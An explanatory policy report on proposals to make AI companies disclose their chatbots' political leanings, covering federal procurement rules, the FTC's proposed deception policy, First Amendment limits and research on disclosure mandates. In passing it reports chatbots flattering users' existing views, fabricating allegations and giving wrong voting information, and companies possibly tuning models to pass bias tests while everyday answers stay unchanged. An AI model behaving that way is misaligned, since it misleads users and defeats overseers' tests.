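# Would requiring AI companies to disclose their models' political leanings change what users do?

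## What a model's political leaning is and how it could be disclosed

The political leaning of an AI model is its tendency to favour one side's positions, framings or parties in its answers. This report covers large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), the researcher Rafael Batista argued that it is hard to know what biases shape the answers because companies reveal little about how they train the models or how the chatbots choose sources. Governments and advocacy groups have proposed to fill this gap with a disclosure mandate, a legal duty on a provider to tell users or the public specified facts about its product, in this case which way the model leans.

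A leaning is different from an error, because an answer can lean politically without containing any mistakes. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post test, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for guides to local ballots. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, an error that anyone with a sample ballot can demonstrate.

A user might ask a model whether a city should adopt rent control, a legal cap on rents or on rent increases. One answer might say, "Rent control helps tenants stay in their homes and gives people on fixed incomes some security about next year's rent." Another might say, "Rent control leads some landlords to sell or convert their flats, which shrinks the supply of rental housing and raises rents for newcomers." Economists have found evidence for both effects, so both answers could pass a fact-check. But someone who reads only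 the first will probably view the policy more favourably than someone who reads only the second. Including both effects in one answer reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it, because readers can still be influenced by which effect comes first, whether the policy is called "tenant protection" or "price control" (both fair names), and whether the answer ends in a verdict.

### How a leaning gets into a model

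A language model starts out as a program that predicts text. Engineers train it on an enormous collection of web pages, books and encyclopedias. At each point in the text, the program predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the word that follows, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. It ends up with a detailed statistical picture of which words tend to follow which. If the collection has more pages that treat rent control as a protection for tenants than pages that treat it as a price ceiling, the model becomes more likely to describe it as a protection for tenants, even if nobody intends it.

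Burtell and Mahmood (2026) argue in *AI Transparency* that Wikipedia is one such influence, and that its editorial biases carry over into what models produce. They write for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump that wants Congress to mandate disclosure. Their support for the claim is an essay by Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who became one of its fiercest critics. The essay is about Wikipedia and does not show how much of any slant there survives the rest of a model's training.

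A model trained only to predict text makes a poor chatbot, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer trains a scoring program on those choices, then adjusts the model towards answers that score well. If most raters prefer the answer about keeping tenants in their homes, the model shifts towards similar answers, even though no one gave it a rule about housing.

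Burtell and Mahmood blame the choice of raters, whom outside contractors recruit among foreign workers and college students, but they give no data on what those raters prefer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign for free expression online, quote the researchers David Rozado and Philip Tetlock as saying that even a representative pool of raters is likely to reproduce the norms and assumptions of its own society and time. The three groups conclude that post-training always involves choices and that developers have no unaltered, neutral model to go back to. They wrote to oppose a federal proposal on AI accuracy, while Burtell and Mahmood want more federal action, but the two sides describe the mechanics in much the same way and disagree mainly about what the law should do.

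Developers can also train a model to reduce its political leaning. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training the model to treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth and quality of analysis. This too takes judgement, since someone has to decide which viewpoints count as opposing and how many there are on an issue such as rent control.

A company could tilt its model on purpose. Burtell and Mahmood cite one exchange as evidence that executives do this. The investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI bias ChatGPT towards "better policies", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". It is at least as easy to read Altman's reply as a joke.

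The easiest way to change a model's leaning is to edit its system prompt, the provider's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message. Users normally never see it. Adding a line such as "On contested policies, give the strongest case for each side" could change the rent-control answer the same day, without retraining, and deleting the line could change it back. Companies that build products on a model write their own system prompts, so the same model can lean differently in two apps.

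This already complicates outside testing. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes a test in which Claude often gave wrong or outdated voting information. Anthropic objected that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test ran through its developer interface. The nonprofit behind the test replied that results on the web version were comparable. Almost any published score for political leaning would face the same kind of dispute.

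A model's political leaning can also depend on the user. NPR followed Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who told ChatGPT that he usually backs Republicans outside the Make America Great Again movement, and then worked through his ballot with it for hours. Johnson called the chatbot "kind of a people pleaser", and Batista warned that such a system may select material that pushes people further in the direction they already lean. If so, two people with different politics could ask about rent control and get answers that lean in opposite directions. A score from tests run without any user history might not describe the answers that either of them gets.

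### Four forms of disclosure

A provider or regulator could publish a model's political leaning in at least four ways. The lines in the table describe invented models.

| Form | Where a user would meet it | Mock-up line |
|---|---|---|
| Published document | The provider's website | "In 1,000 matched pairs of requests, the left-wing request got the fuller answer in 140 pairs and the right-wing request in 60." |
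| Summary label or score | The sign-up page or app store | "Political leaning: slightly left (−2 on a scale from −10 to +10)." |
| Notice inside the conversation | Next to an answer | "In tests, this assistant's answers on housing policy leaned left." |
| Public register of scores | The website of a regulator or outside body | "Model X: −2. Model Y: +1. Model Z: no score filed." |

Some companies already publish documents about their models voluntarily. The usual kind is the model card (or system card), which describes how a model was made and tested and what its limits are. The mock-up line above would belong in one, and Anthropic published something similar in its 2025 post, which gave even-handedness results for six models. A company can also publish its system prompt, or a longer statement of how it wants the model to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Burtell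 and Mahmood want Congress to require such a statement, which they call a system specification, from the largest developers. They complain that most companies publish nothing, and that the existing documents lack the detail an outsider would need to check a model against them. Even with a specification that promises balance on rent control, a company's model can still lean, and only test results would reveal it.

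Labels and scores are quicker to read but leave out that detail. "Slightly left", for example, doesn't show which topics were chosen, which country's centre counts as zero, or how much the leaning differs between issues such as housing and abortion.

A notice inside the conversation reaches people while they are using the model, and its wording matters. A generic notice warns only that a model may be biased, so readers learn to be wary but not which way to correct for the bias. A directional notice, like the one in the table, names the side towards which the model leans. This lets readers correct for it, but it also gives people on one side a reason to take offence and people on the other a reason to feel comfortable with the model.

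A register puts competing products side by side, which the other forms of disclosure do badly. It also requires the most effort from users, who would have to leave the chatbot to find it.

### From disclosure to behaviour

A disclosure can change what users do only if it is accurate and they notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it. Some users drop out at each step, so a low rate at an early step can leave very few who act. As an illustration, if half of users notice a label, half of those understand it, half of those believe it and half of those act on it, about 6 in 100 do anything differently. If only 5% notice it and the other rates stay the same, fewer than 1 in 100 do.

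A notice can fail on accuracy and still pass every other step. The better it does on those steps, the more harm it causes, because people then correct for a slant that isn't there. It is also unclear what the notice should be accurate about. It could report a test score or perceived slant, which is the leaning that ordinary readers see in a model's answers regardless of its test score. A user who reads "slightly left" above answers that seem balanced may well stop believing the notice.

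Burtell and Mahmood expect child-safety groups to turn technical test results into guidance for parents, much as they do with film ratings. Journalists or campaign groups could do the same for political scores. Many users could then learn the results even if almost none of them read the dense original document, though the summaries might be slanted.

Disclosure could also have an effect without users paying attention to it, because a company that must publish an embarrassing number may change its model to get a better one. This is a provider response, a change that a company makes to its product because it must disclose something about it. Burtell and Mahmood recount two similar episodes. In February 2024 Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of America's Founding Fathers as black women, and within weeks Google had apologised and changed the product. In 2025 Reuters obtained internal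 Meta rules that allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages after journalists asked about them. Meta's case is the closer parallel because Reuters exposed a written specification. However, both companies were reacting to a scandal, unlike a company that reports a score of −2 in an annual filing. A provider could also tune the model to the test without changing its everyday answers, or make it decline all political questions.

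As for the users who do react, the person asking about rent control could do several things:

- switch to another model, either a more neutral one or one that leans their own way;
- check the answer elsewhere;
- discount it, giving less weight to whatever favours the side the model is said to favour;
- argue back, for instance by asking for the landlords' case;
- stop using chatbots for politics.

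Advocates of disclosure mostly have switching in mind. Burtell and Mahmood write of consumers who "vote with their feet". Switching and quitting would show up in a company's usage data, but discounting happens in the reader's head, so researchers can measure it only through experiments or surveys. Readers can also discount too much, for example by rejecting a sound finding about tenants because they have learned that the model leans left.

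### How many people ask chatbots about politics

A disclosure can matter only to people who ask chatbots political questions, and estimates of their number in late 2026 vary widely. In a mid-October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults, about half used chatbots, but only 8% were using them for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). In a poll of 2,140 adults three weeks earlier, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Schaul and Duncan cite the highest figure, from a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information.

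Much of the spread probably comes from wording. Pew asked about chatbots and about what people were doing at the time. The question in the poll that Labow describes covered AI in general, which could include the AI summaries above search results, and the poll counted intentions. Pew's 8% is therefore the safer starting figure for election use when the notice appears inside a chatbot. If that 8% is halved at each step described above, about one American adult in 200 would change what they do.

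News is a somewhat more common use. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year before, while 65% never did. Of those who ever get news this way, 57% said they run into inaccurate information at least sometimes. That they still use chatbots for news is some reason to doubt that a notice would drive people away, although anyone who had quit because of inaccuracies would not be in that group.

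The local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) says that, of the people in the October survey who used chatbots this way, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, and 71% checked things they had heard or read elsewhere. People in the last group use chatbots to check other sources, so they would have to reverse that habit to follow a notice about verifying a chatbot's answers. These percentages are based on only 427 election users, with a margin of error of 5.7 points.

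Conversation records are consistent with the lower survey figures. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) drew on 250,000 Claude conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for, which would be some 25 conversations in a sample of that size. A separate analysis of Claude data, *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, put politics at only about half a percent of US conversations, the same share as home furnishing, and found that 3% of the political ones ended in advice or a recommendation. The tenfold gap between 5.75% and half a percent seems to come from different definitions, since Anthropic's broad count includes policy research and help with government services. A model's leaning could show in those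 conversations too. For example, a student writing an essay might ask the rent-control question, yet truthfully tell a pollster that they had never asked a chatbot about an election.

Political use also jumps near elections. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help weighing the options or deciding how to vote. Press coverage of such contests is thin, so these users have little else to check the answer against.

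## The rules proposed and in force

Most people who ask chatbots about politics would learn nothing about the models' political leanings from the rules that exist so far. The federal rules in force cover only models the government buys, and vendors give their documents to the agencies buying them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has proposed a policy meant for ordinary users. It would press companies to reveal that they have deliberately steered a model away from what users expect, but that would not necessarily reveal which way the model leans.

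### What vendors must tell federal buyers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), on July 23, 2025. Any large language model that a federal agency buys must be built in line with the order's two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless the user prompts them or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

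The word "intentionally" narrows the rule considerably. If a model describes rent control as a protection for tenants only because most of its training text did, nobody encoded that judgement on purpose. The exception matters just as much, because it lets a developer build in a partisan judgement as long as users can easily find out about it. Trump told the White House budget office to let vendors meet this transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, test results or other documents. He also told it to avoid, where practicable, making vendors reveal a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

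The budget office issued its instructions to agencies in December 2025, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Whenever an agency invites bids for a language model, it must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a model card, system card or data card (a vendor need not have all three);
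- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles.

None of these has to mention politics. An agency that wants more assurance may also request system prompts, a description of what the safety filters block, any changes made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal one (which would include a US state's), and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. The memo's example is a paired-prompt test, which gives a model matching requests from opposite political sides and compares the answers. Of these items, the bias tests would come closest to measuring political leaning, but agencies don't have to request them and probably won't for many purchases. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for example, the budget office expects truth-seeking to matter more than neutrality.

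The memo does not require the agency that receives these documents to publish them or show them to the employees who use the model, even though the exception in the order depends on what the end user can find out. The public could still benefit indirectly. Unlike most customers, a federal agency employs people to read vendors' documents, and it may use those documents to compare competing bids. A company that wants the contract therefore has a reason to change its model to improve an embarrassing test result. It might make that change for everyone or only in a version for government use. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out that the public cannot see what those versions contain.

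Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy campaigns for stricter rules on government AI, also objects that the memo sets no minimum level of detail for the cards. A vendor can file generic text, and the card for the Grok 4.1 model from Elon Musk's xAI did not contain the word "bias". User complaints usually go only to the vendor, which decides whether to act on them. Most of the large developers already had contracts when the memo appeared, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", before extending them at the latest.

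Enforcement looks weak too. A coalition that included Hickok's group warned the budget office that buying Grok violated the order, citing conspiracy theories and Holocaust-denial talking points that Grok had produced. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok is a critic with a stake in the dispute, but the episode suggests that an agency can have evidence of a model's slant and keep the model anyway. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

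### How agencies have applied the memo

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting officers to write both principles into new solicitations and orders, and HUD, the housing department, also issued an instruction. The Pentagon's guidance came later, on October 20. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the guidance makes compliance mandatory but lets buyers adapt the templates. In one template, the office that needs the model selects the transparency requirements for that purchase. Two offices buying the same model could therefore ask for different documents, and only one might see a political test.

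The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that agencies across the government can use, changed its position twice. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts to ensure" that a model followed the "unbiased AI principles". The June draft removed that qualifier and required contractors to ensure it, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that complained about the draft, and the principles were one of the objections, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

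In the final clause, GSA mostly dropped the phrase and removed the ban on embedding partisan judgements. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now make only "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government keeps the right to run its own automated tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the effective date as October 19 and says that a formal rulemaking will follow. The Pentagon sent out its templates on October 20, and they are still based on the two principles.

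One item in the GSA clause comes close to requiring contractors to report a model's leaning. It gives a contractor seven days to tell the government about any material change that materially increases bias in the model's output. But a contractor whose model has leaned the same way since the contract began has nothing to report, and notice of a change goes only to the government.

### The FTC's theory of deception

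The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply to products that the public uses. Trump ordered such a statement in December 2025, and the FTC (2026) approved this one for public comment by a vote of 2–0. It appeared in the Federal Register on July 7, 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 41638). The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version seems to have followed. A final version would tell companies how the FTC means to enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act, which already prohibits deceptive practices, but would create no new duty.

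A company breaks that law if something it says or leaves out is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect what they decide. The FTC argues that AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their chatbots aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. It quotes advertising slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "truth-seeking AI companion". It says consumers have come to trust the products as a result, and cites a developer's finding that users accept answers without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. The FTC concludes that a company has probably deceived its customers, whatever its motive, if it designed its model to serve some other goal without disclosing this.

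Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* quotes the FTC's main example, a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". The FTC leaves out hallucinations, the false statements that models produce by mistake. Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* notes the change from the agency's earlier AI work, which mostly dealt with exaggerated claims about what a product could do.

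This theory covers much less than political leaning. Suppose a company supports rent control, trains its model to play down the landlords' case, and advertises the model as an impartial expert. The FTC would have a plausible complaint. If another company's model gives the same answer because of the web pages it learned from and the raters who marked its drafts, nobody chose that result, so the FTC's theory probably does not cover it, even though the reader is in the same position. The theory could also require disclosure when a model shows no leaning on any political test, because its maker might have trained it with an undisclosed social goal.

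### The way out through disclosure

A company may put other goals ahead of accuracy if it tells users clearly. The law firm's summary in Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026) sets out a demanding standard for doing so:

- A disclaimer buried in the terms of service does not count.
- A single early notice that later disappears into fine print is unlikely to be enough.
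- The further the model's design departs from what users would expect, the more visible and persistent the notice must be.
- The notice must be prominent and unambiguous enough to change the impression that a consumer would otherwise take away.

The last requirement is unusual because it depends on a notice's effect on readers. A company can satisfy many disclosure rules by printing the right words in the right place, even if nobody takes them in. Under the FTC's approach, an accurate notice that almost nobody reads would fail. Of the steps from disclosure to behaviour, users would have to notice, understand and believe the disclosure, but they would not have to act on it. Someone who now believes that a chatbot favours tenants but still asks it about rent control is no longer deceived, so the FTC would have no further objection.

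A company could check whether it meets this standard before being sued. The FTC already relies on surveys and on copy tests, in which researchers show people an advertisement and ask what they took from it. Researchers could do the same with a notice inside a chatbot: show it to one group, leave it out for another, and ask both how the model handles contested questions. The FTC has not said how large a difference would be enough. Steptoe finds little guidance in the statement on what an adequate disclosure would look like, beyond the warning that boilerplate is unlikely to suffice. (Boilerplate is standard text that a company shows to everyone and that almost nobody reads or acts on.)

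The FTC's sample wording would tell users that the system is "designed to produce outputs that prioritize certain objectives over what users request". This is stronger than a generic notice because the company admits to the practice, but it is little help to a user with a political question. Unless the company also named the objective, someone asking about rent control would not know whether to correct the answer in favor of landlords or tenants.

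Few companies would want to show such a notice permanently beside their answers. Because the standard is so vague, some would probably drop the objective instead, or stop advertising their products as experts, since the theory depends on a gap between what a company promises and what it does. Changing the advertising would be cheaper and would leave the model's answers unchanged.

The policy may also be short-lived. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that two Republican commissioners passed it on the president's instruction, and that commissioners the president can remove at will are likely to follow each administration's priorities more closely.

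### Objections to the FTC's proposal

The comment period ended on July 31. One of the fuller responses, *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026), came from a former head of the FTC's policy planning office. Sayyed accepts that undisclosed steering can deceive people but argues that the agency has skipped the evidence its own rules require. Slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" are puffery, vague boasts that the FTC has long assumed nobody takes literally. To show that consumers read a specific promise into them, the FTC would normally need surveys or similar proof for each company. The 90% figure shows that people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about how the company trained the model. They could be relying on a system that they expect to balance accuracy against safety, law and tone.

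This objection seems right. If users already assume that chatbots lean politically, requiring companies to tell them so doesn't correct a false impression.

Sayyed also finds the proposal lopsided. Its examples of improper goals all come from the left, such as equity and avoiding disparate impact, while a footnote exempts refusals for cybersecurity and some other reasons. But a user whose request runs into an unannounced safety rule also gets a steered answer. Sayyed would require disclosure in both cases or in neither, unless the FTC can show that consumers expect one kind of steering and not the other.

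The remaining difficulty is defining "accurate". Sayyed points out that a request for marriage advice or a judgement on a disputed historical question has many defensible answers and no single best one against which to measure distortion. Much of political leaning appears in answers to questions like these. Both of the rent-control answers described earlier were true, but they differed in what they mentioned. Sayyed would confine the FTC to things it can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. This narrower rule would be easier to defend in court but would not cover most of what users mean when they call a chatbot biased. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, goes further and argues that judging whether ideological speech is truthful is well outside the FTC's expertise.

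### State law and Congress

The state law in this dispute is not about political leaning. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the FTC's target as companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups, including to comply with a Colorado law. According to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), that law dealt with "algorithmic discrimination", or AI output that might lead to decisions disfavouring people. Such discrimination is separate from political leaning, since a hiring tool can disadvantage older applicants without favouring either party. Colorado had already replaced its original rules by the time of the FTC's proposal, and Sayyed cites a 2026 bill, SB 26-189, as the state law at issue.

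The FTC argues that a state law forcing a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, and that the federal law then prevails. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the agency as calling that conflict obvious. Sayyed replies that the FTC itself leaves companies a way to avoid the conflict, because a company could adjust its model to satisfy Colorado and then tell users that it had done so. If Sayyed is right, companies in such a state would probably issue more notices, which would describe a legal constraint on the model but not its politics.

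Members of Congress have introduced bills, including the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) in the House and one from Senators Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford in September 2026. Burtell and Mahmood's proposal for a published system specification would also need a statute. A law requiring companies to publish how they built and tested their models would not necessarily cover political leaning, because a company that runs no political tests has no results to publish. To cover it, the law would have to explicitly require political testing or authorise an agency to require it, which would draw Congress into the constitutional dispute.

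### Why "we lean left" may be unconstitutional

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things, as well as its power to silence them. Courts give the government more room to require disclosures in commerce. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they could still owe litigation costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to mention those costs, because this was "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about his own terms.

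The Court refused to extend this exception in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The notice did not describe the centres' own services, and its subject was controversial.

Supporters of a mandate can argue that a notice about a model's leaning resembles the fact the lawyer left out. The notice describes the company's own product, which the company knows far better than its users do, and the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial claims. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because so many Americans now get information through them. The FTC's version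 also lets companies drop the undisclosed objective instead of announcing it.

Opponents object that disclosure rules would force companies to describe themselves. Sayyed accepts that the government can probably require a factual account of a system's objectives and limits, but sees a problem if a company must adopt the government's contested description of its design choices, for instance by announcing that it puts "ideology" ahead of what users want. TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, adds that the FTC has generally avoided First Amendment problems by limiting itself to commercial speech. That category plainly covers a chatbot's advertising, but an answer to a question about rent control looks much more like an opinion column.

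In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as expression, and held that the government may not regulate to rebalance private speech it considers skewed. The Court did not decide whether training a language model is also expression. If it is, companies could also challenge a leaning notice as an indirect way to push their models towards the government's preferred centre, and the FTC's one-sided examples would support their case.

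Two federal appeals court decisions suggest how judges might treat a mandatory notice of a model's political leanings. Texas had ordered booksellers to rate the sexual content of books they sold to public schools. In *Book People v. Wong* (2024), the Fifth Circuit found the ratings neither factual nor uncontroversial, because a bookseller had to weigh several factors and community standards to reach each one. California had ordered large social media companies to report how their rules treated categories such as hate speech and extremism. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment, and objected that companies had to restate their own policies in the state's terms.

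A label such as "slightly left" has the same weakness as the Texas ratings, because people disagree for political reasons about the choices behind it, such as which topics count and where the centre lies. A requirement to publish the system prompt is much easier to defend, because the company has already written the text and can publish it word for word without making political judgements or using the government's terms. Companies could hardly call the text inaccurate, though they could still object that it is a trade secret or that the law singles out their editorial instructions.

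Test results fall in between. A count such as 140 fuller answers for the left and 60 for the right in 1,000 matched pairs is a factual record that anyone with the same test and model version can check. But the choice of pairs is open to dispute. If a regulator picks them, a company can argue that the count reflects the government's opinion about which issues matter and what a fair answer looks like. If the company picks them, this objection mostly disappears, but the company can choose a flattering test, and users cannot compare its result with a competitor's.

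The disclosures that are safest in court are therefore mostly the hardest for an ordinary user to apply. A model can lean even when its system prompt calls for balance, so reading the prompt could leave someone asking about rent control too confident in the answer. A raw count is better because it gives a direction and also shows that the two sides did equally well in the other 800 pairs, which the label "slightly left" hides. But the reader still has to work out what the count means for the answer on the screen. A count placed in a technical document will probably satisfy *Zauderer* but not the FTC's standard, which requires a disclosure to change users' impressions.

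A rule could combine the two by putting the count in the conversation, in one plain sentence with a link to the method. This would work as a directional notice without making the company call itself left-wing, though a court could still find it too burdensome if it had to appear beside every political answer. The government, a newspaper or a university can publish ratings in its own name without forcing any company to say anything. Federal buyers also avoid most of the problem, because a vendor that dislikes the terms can decline the sale. So far, the rules mention paired political tests only for federal contracts.

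## Four views of what disclosure would do

A notice about a model's political leaning could be accurate and upheld in court, and still have no effect on anyone. Some advocates expect notices to inform users, while sceptics expect users to ignore or misuse them. A group of policy researchers thinks disclosure works mainly by putting pressure on companies. Some researchers who study audits doubt that a company's account of its own product is very useful unless outsiders do the testing. Much of the theory comes from older arguments about mortgages, pollution, food labels and hiring software, so applying it to chatbots takes some guesswork.

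### Disclosure informs users

Users cannot see most of the information they would need to spot a slant. Someone who asks whether a city should adopt rent control gets one answer, and nothing in it shows which arguments the model left out. Burtell and Mahmood write that the public caught the problem with Google's image generator only because its pictures contradicted basic historical facts, and policy questions have no comparable benchmark.

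A determined user could ask matching questions from both sides and compare the answers, but a few comparisons would be weak evidence of a model's leaning. The invented model gave the left-wing request the fuller answer in 140 of 1,000 matched pairs and the right-wing request in 60. A user who tried ten of those pairs at random would find no overall difference, or a difference in the wrong direction, about four times in ten. The company can run all 1,000 pairs and so learn something about its product that customers can't easily learn themselves, which is the usual economic argument for requiring sellers to disclose.

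Users who know a model's political leaning can consider it when choosing a chatbot. Burtell and Mahmood do not want the government to decide where companies set the "ideological dial", but they think "the American people deserve to know where the dial is set". Switching is easier in this market than in most, because a dissatisfied user can open a rival chatbot within seconds, often for free.

Users who stay with a model can allow for its disclosed leaning when they read its answers. If an assistant is known to favour tenants and leaves out landlords' arguments, a reader can attribute the omission to that leaning rather than conclude that landlords have no case. The same knowledge makes an unexpected answer more persuasive. If a model known to lean left argues against rent control, its leaning probably doesn't explain the answer, so the reader has more reason to take the argument seriously.

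Burtell and Mahmood also expect disclosure to give judges a factual basis in defamation and negligence cases. They mention a Google model that invented criminal allegations against Senator Marsha Blackburn. This benefit seems real but has little to do with political leaning, since a person can sue over a false accusation but not over an answer that gives too little space to landlords' views.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) supports the FTC's proposal but wants a different kind of notice: a label on individual answers that rely heavily on media controlled by adversarial governments, so that people can "judge the reliability for themselves". FDD models this on the existing rule that endorsers must reveal hidden connections to the seller, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether the endorsement is true. FDD thinks readers need the label because they rarely open the sources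 that an AI summary cites.

A label on one answer is more useful than a score for the whole model, because it gives the reader something specific to check. But FDD's idea is hard to extend to domestic politics. A company can list the outlets that the Russian or Chinese state controls, but people would dispute any list of "left-leaning sources". And when a slant comes from word choice or the order of the points, there is no source to label.

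In the example above, the model treated both sides equally in 800 of 1,000 pairs, so a reader who discounts every answer because of the overall score will usually correct for a slant that isn't there. A notice limited to one topic, such as housing, would reduce this problem if the leaning is stronger on that topic.

Some critics accept that users benefit from knowing a model's leaning but see no need for a mandate. Purnell and Thierer (2026), writing for a free-market think tank in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, compare chatbots with video games. Games can promote political values without a warning on the box, and professional reviewers tell buyers what to expect. Chatbot users can already consult public research, such as a Washington Post test of political bias. They also argue that enforcing a mandate would be dangerous. To check a company's disclosure, officials would have to compare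 its stated ideology with its code and its model's answers, and future administrations would use that power against speech they disliked.

Enforcement is less of a worry where a company only has to report a count from a test that officials can rerun. The comparison with games is also imperfect. A reviewer can finish a game and describe nearly all of it, but nobody can read every answer a chatbot might give, and the company can change those answers after the review appears.

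### Disclosure fails

Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Carl Schneider, who teaches law and medicine at the University of Michigan, developed the broadest case against disclosure mandates. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their book of the same name, Ben-Shahar (2014) repeats the book's opening judgement that these mandates may be both the most widely used and the least effective tool of American regulation.

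Lawmakers require disclosures because ordinary people know less than the specialists they deal with. But *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), an essay by the same two scholars in The Regulatory Review, points out that people who lack expertise also struggle to use complex information once they have it. The same problem arises with political leaning. To correct an answer on rent control, a reader told that the model is "slightly left" has to know which position is left-wing and what a fairer answer would have included, and readers who know both need the notice least.

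Ben-Shahar then distinguishes two ways people can get too much information. The "overload problem" occurs when a single disclosure is too long or too technical. The "accumulation problem" occurs when people encounter so many disclosures that they could attend to only a few, even if each were excellent. Shortening a notice helps with overload but not accumulation.

His example is a mortgage form that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau carefully redesigned. The new version did well in laboratory tests, but at a real closing it is one of at least 50 forms borrowers receive. A political notice would likewise appear alongside the cookie banner, the privacy policy, the terms of service and the reminder that chatbots make mistakes. A copy test could miss this problem because participants pay attention to the one thing researchers show them.

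Ben-Shahar compares people's attention to common land open to every lawmaker. Each new notice uses up a little of that attention and makes existing notices less effective, but the lawmakers who write it consider only the problem in front of them. By this argument, even a harmless-looking line about politics does harm if it makes users less likely to read a warning about medical advice.

Simplifying notices has been the standard remedy for decades, and Ben-Shahar thinks it has achieved little. He is no more hopeful about designing notices around known mental biases, because a design that corrects one bias can trigger another. A notice about political leaning, for example, might stop some readers from trusting a slanted answer but lead others to trust the company more for its candor. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law review article that came before the book, Ben-Shahar and Schneider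 go further and argue that mandates often harm the people they are meant to help.

Ben-Shahar argues that disclosure is popular for political reasons, even if it works badly. It appeals both to people who want to protect consumers and to people who want to leave choices to individuals, and companies prefer it to stricter rules, so legislatures pass mandates without opposition. AI and politics are a partial exception, because the FTC's proposal has drawn many opponents, including Purnell and Thierer. Disclosure still attracts lawmakers because it lets them act on complaints about biased chatbots without deciding what an unbiased chatbot would be.

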